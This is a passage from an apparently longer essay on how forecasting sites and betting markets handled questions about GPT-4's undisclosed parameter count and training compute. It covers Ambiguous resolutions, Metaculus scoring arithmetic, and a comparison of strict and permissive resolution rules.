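The estimates differ most on the relative size of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Going by price and speed, GPT-4o is an eighth the size of GPT-4, but Li's first version made it slightly larger than GPT-4, and his revised scores make it a little under two-thirds as large. This may be partly because Erdil scaled down GPT-4's total parameters and the number used for each token by the same factor, as if GPT-4o used the same share of its parameters. A model with many parameters that used very few for each token could be cheap and fast and still store a lot of facts.

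OpenAI has not settled these disagreements. In spring 2026, three years after GPT-4's release, Li and Nikolić both said they did their work because the big labs are secretive. Even so, the results table in Li's revised paper lists GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters, about three times his own method's estimate.

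## How the second question resolved, and why a compute question got a number

Metaculus also resolved its second question on GPT-4's size as Ambiguous, although this time OpenAI had released the model well before the deadline. Metaculus lists 70 forecasters and a final median of 1,765 billion parameters, with an interquartile range of 1,678 to 1,849 billion. The top of that range is 10% above the bottom, whereas on the first question it was six times the bottom.

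The median almost matches Hotz's 1,760 billion, and the 1.8 trillion from SemiAnalysis also falls inside the interquartile range. Forecasters had evidently taken their number from the leaks, so their agreement adds no separate evidence about GPT-4. Some may have forecast the leaked number without trusting it very much, because questions that resolve as ambiguous earn no score. A forecaster only had to consider cases in which an administrator eventually entered a number, and if OpenAI stayed silent, that number would most likely be the leaked one.

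The forecast also helps to establish when the question resolved. Hotz spoke in June 2023, so people were still updating their forecasts two months after Metaculus had introduced "Annulled" as a separate label. "Ambiguous" therefore probably had its narrower meaning here, that the facts were unclear or unpublished. The question probably resolved on 1 January 2025, when Barnett's compute question, which had the same deadline and almost the same title, also resolved as Ambiguous. The most likely explanation is that the criteria required a figure from OpenAI, or at least an undisputed one, and nobody had one 21 months after GPT-4's release.

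The vague word "parameters" was probably not the obstacle. Metaculus' question on China's Wu Dao was no more specific in its title, and Wu Dao 2.0 is also a mixture of experts. Metaculus still resolved that question in January 2024, at the total of 1.75 trillion parameters that the developer, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had announced in 2021.

### Two questions about training compute

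OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute as well, yet one of two Metaculus questions about it got a numerical answer.

| Question | Forecasters | Final median | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's parameters, second question | 70 | 1,765 billion | Ambiguous | Probably 1 January 2025 |
| GPT-4's compute (Tamay) | 43 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 October 2023 |
| GPT-4's compute (Barnett) | 24 | 3.89 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Ambiguous | 1 January 2025 |
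| Wu Dao's parameters | 39 | 4,431 billion | 1,750 billion | 4 January 2024 |

*How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) resolved to a number. OpenAI had published nothing, so the administrator must have accepted an outside estimate, almost certainly Epoch AI's, which is also 2.1 × 10²⁵. A later Manifold market, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, supports this. It seems to be by the same person, Tamay Besiroglu, and its rules use OpenAI's own number if there is one, and otherwise the first credible estimate in a linked public database. If the GPT-4 question had a similar fallback, that would explain how Metaculus could settle it ten weeks before its scheduled close.

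Epoch AI estimated the figure from the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates it as low-precision. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's data from early 2025, gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to a note beside the interval, the figure is "a rough estimate based on public information", and Epoch AI had much less information than for most other models.

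The table lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for GPT-4. At the 160 trillion operations per second that McAleese assumed for each chip, they would need about two months:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 1.6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or 61 days

This calculation doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has or how they are arranged. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate its training compute to within a small factor, but can infer little about the total parameters of a mixture of experts. The parameter entry for GPT-4 is blank in the early 2025 table, so the table could not have resolved a parameter question that used it as a fallback.

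The compute figure also seems to be older than the detailed leaks, which came in June and July 2023. On 30 May, Metaculus opened a question titled *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP* (2023), and the title equates that amount with about 10% of GPT-4. An administrator could therefore use the estimate without deciding whether the leaks were true.

Barnett's question resolved as Ambiguous even though the same estimate had been available for more than a year and a half. The simplest explanation is that the question's criteria were stricter, although two administrators could also have judged similar wording differently. Metaculus' competition rules leave final resolutions to the site's "sole discretion".

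Barnett's forecasters were lucky not to be scored. When 21 people had answered, the interquartile range of their forecasts was 2.0 to 9.1 billion petaFLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 21 billion petaFLOP, more than twice the top of that range. The final median was still only 3.89 billion, so most of these forecasters had either not gone back to the question or not believed the estimate. Tamay's forecasters did much better, with a final median inside Epoch AI's interval.

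### What an Ambiguous result does to scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density when the outcome is a number on a range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this a proper rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. The two main versions are the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat one that treats every outcome as equally likely, and the Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts. Both are averaged over the life of the question, so a good forecast counts for more the longer it stands.

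The two scores can differ widely, as they did on the Wu Dao question. The community's Baseline score was −27.9, because forecasters were too confident about growth and put most of their probability on much larger models. Its Peer score was 110.6, which means that most individual forecasters did much worse than the community forecast.

An Ambiguous result gives forecasters neither score, and if the question is in a prize competition, it stops counting towards the prizes. Metaculus defends this mainly as a matter of fairness. If two people read the criteria carefully and interpret them in different but reasonable ways, any numerical result will penalize one of them for something other than bad forecasting. GPT-4's two possible parameter counts are a good example.

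If Metaculus might drop a question, an honest forecaster should predict the number it would enter if it did resolve the question. This possibility doesn't by itself reward dishonest forecasts, but it does make effort less worthwhile. Someone who expects OpenAI to keep the parameter count secret has little reason to study scaling laws or update an old forecast when better evidence appears.

The effect on the overall record may matter more. When Prieto (2023) assessed a set of Metaculus forecasts on AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Some of the others weren't due yet. But any such study has to leave out questions that resolved as Ambiguous, so it can't measure how well people forecast what AI companies choose to hide.

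### How the two crowds might have scored

If Metaculus had resolved both parameter questions at 1.8 trillion, the published quartiles would allow a rough comparison of the final forecasts with a flat forecast. This assumes each question used a logarithmic scale.

The first question's range ran from 175 to 50,000 billion, and half of the probability lay between 1,445 and 8,909 billion. On a logarithmic scale, that interval takes up about a third of the range:

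ln(8,909 ÷ 1,445) ÷ ln(50,000 ÷ 175) = 1.82 ÷ 5.66 ≈ 0.32

A flat forecast would put 32% of its probability there and the crowd put 50%, so the crowd's density was about 50 ÷ 32, or 1.6 times as high. The second question's range ran from 175 to 10,000 billion, and its interquartile range takes up much less of it:

ln(1,849 ÷ 1,678) ÷ ln(10,000 ÷ 175) = 0.097 ÷ 4.05 ≈ 0.024

On the second question, the crowd put 50% of its probability in a range where a flat forecast would put 2.4%, so its density there was about 21 times as high. The limits in the *Scores FAQ* imply that a Baseline score is roughly 50 times the natural logarithm of this ratio. That gives the crowd about 22 points on the first question and about 152 on the second. The average Baseline score on number and date questions is 13, and the maximum is 183.

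A score of 152 would be excellent, but it would mostly reflect that people had read the news. The first crowd had to stop forecasting in July 2021, before there was anything to leak. The second crowd's real score would also have included its forecasts from before June 2023, which were presumably much less precise.

Counting only the roughly 277 billion active parameters would reverse the result. At that value, a bell-shaped curve fitted to the first forecast has about 0.28 times the density of a flat forecast. A similar curve fitted to the second forecast has almost no density there, so its score would depend on the minimum density of 0.01 that Metaculus adds to every forecast.

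| Hypothetical answer | First crowd's density | First crowd's score | Second crowd's density | Second crowd's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion (total) | 1.6 times flat | About 22 | 21 times flat | About 152 |
| 277 billion (active) | 0.28 times flat | About −60 | Near the 0.01 minimum | As low as −230 |

The last score is a worst case. The second crowd put 0.3% of its probability below 175 billion, more than the fitted curve puts there, so its real penalty might have been smaller. Even so, a forecast this narrow could score very well or very badly depending on a definition that the title did not specify.

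### Rules in other markets

Betting sites faced the same problem, and some had looser rules. The Polymarket question that ran into trouble in April 2023 asked whether GPT-4 had at least 500 billion parameters. On Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket prices, the page *Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?* gives the basis for resolution as a "consensus of credible reporting" and the last price as 50 cents. A winning share pays a dollar, and Orrery's page for a settled market, *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?*, shows 100 cents. The 50-cent price therefore suggests that Polymarket split the money evenly between the two sides, although it could be a leftover price from a market where nobody was trading.

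If Polymarket did split the money, it was being cautious. The leaked sizes varied, but all were at least double the threshold. Unlike an Ambiguous result on Metaculus, an even split still creates winners and losers. Someone who bought "yes" at 30 cents would make 20 cents a share, and someone who bought at 70 would lose 20.

In Manifold's *Is GPT-4 a mixture of experts?*, traders argued about whether the leaks were enough. One thought there was already a broad consensus. Another replied that there had only been "some leaks", and a third suggested that OpenAI might be planting a false story to send its rivals into dead-end research. The creator reopened trading because OpenAI had confirmed nothing, then resolved the market as Yes on 19 March (probably in 2024) after a trader pointed to a possible hint, probably Nvidia's mention of "GPT-MoE" that month. Nvidia had not said that this was GPT-4,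 so the creator resolved the market without official confirmation.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* has stricter rules. It accepts confirmation from OpenAI or Microsoft, from their current or former executives, or from staff who worked directly on the model. Journalists' reports count only if the information clearly comes from one of those sources. The creator allowed until 2030 for confirmation because OpenAI had been so secretive about GPT-4. When a trader asked how to count parameters in a mixture of experts, the creator answered that whoever reported the number would decide. The creator therefore doesn't have to choose a counting method, but traders don't know which one will apply when they bet.

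The rules for OpenAI's video model Sora were looser. Manifold's *How many parameters does the OpenAI Sora model unveiled in February 2024* accepted media reports that its creator judged reliable. If the number was still unknown at the end of 2025, the market would resolve as N/A, Manifold's equivalent of Ambiguous. In July 2025, with no number reported, the creator warned that the market might resolve as N/A early.

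### Strict or permissive?

GPT-4's own history is the best argument for strict rules. A rule that accepted reliable media reports could easily have let through the 100 trillion parameters that Feldman gave to Wired, more than 50 times the later leaked figures. Strict rules also keep administrators from having to choose between Semafor's 1 trillion and SemiAnalysis's 1.8 trillion, a choice that would have decided whether the crowd did very well or very badly on Metaculus' second question.

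The same disagreement doesn't change the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 500 billion. Permissive rules therefore work better for coarse questions than for exact ones. They also suit sites where someone is responsible for deciding how questions resolve. At Kalshi, another betting site, a staff member judges whether events meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column on disputed markets.

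Strict rules have a drawback that is easy to overlook because a void result looks neutral. Voiding a market takes away the winnings of anyone who read the question correctly. A trader in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argued that people who demand N/A are usually the ones who stand to lose, which is a reason to refuse. The 70 Metaculus forecasters lost no money, but those who spotted the mixture of experts early got no credit for it.

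Tamay's question suggests a reasonable compromise: use the developer's figure if there is one, and otherwise a named outside estimate. The drawback is that forecasters are then partly predicting the estimator's assumptions. The top of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is more than five times the bottom, so the gap between the crowd's 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the official answer of 2.1 × 10²⁵ may reflect Epoch AI's method as much as the forecasters' judgment. Resolving a question this way still seems better than having no result, provided everyone knows the rule before forecasting.

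The parameter question would also have needed to specify total or active parameters, and to rely on a person rather than a database to judge the leaks. Metaculus allows this through a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria who decides the result, but it reserves these councils for questions it considers especially important.
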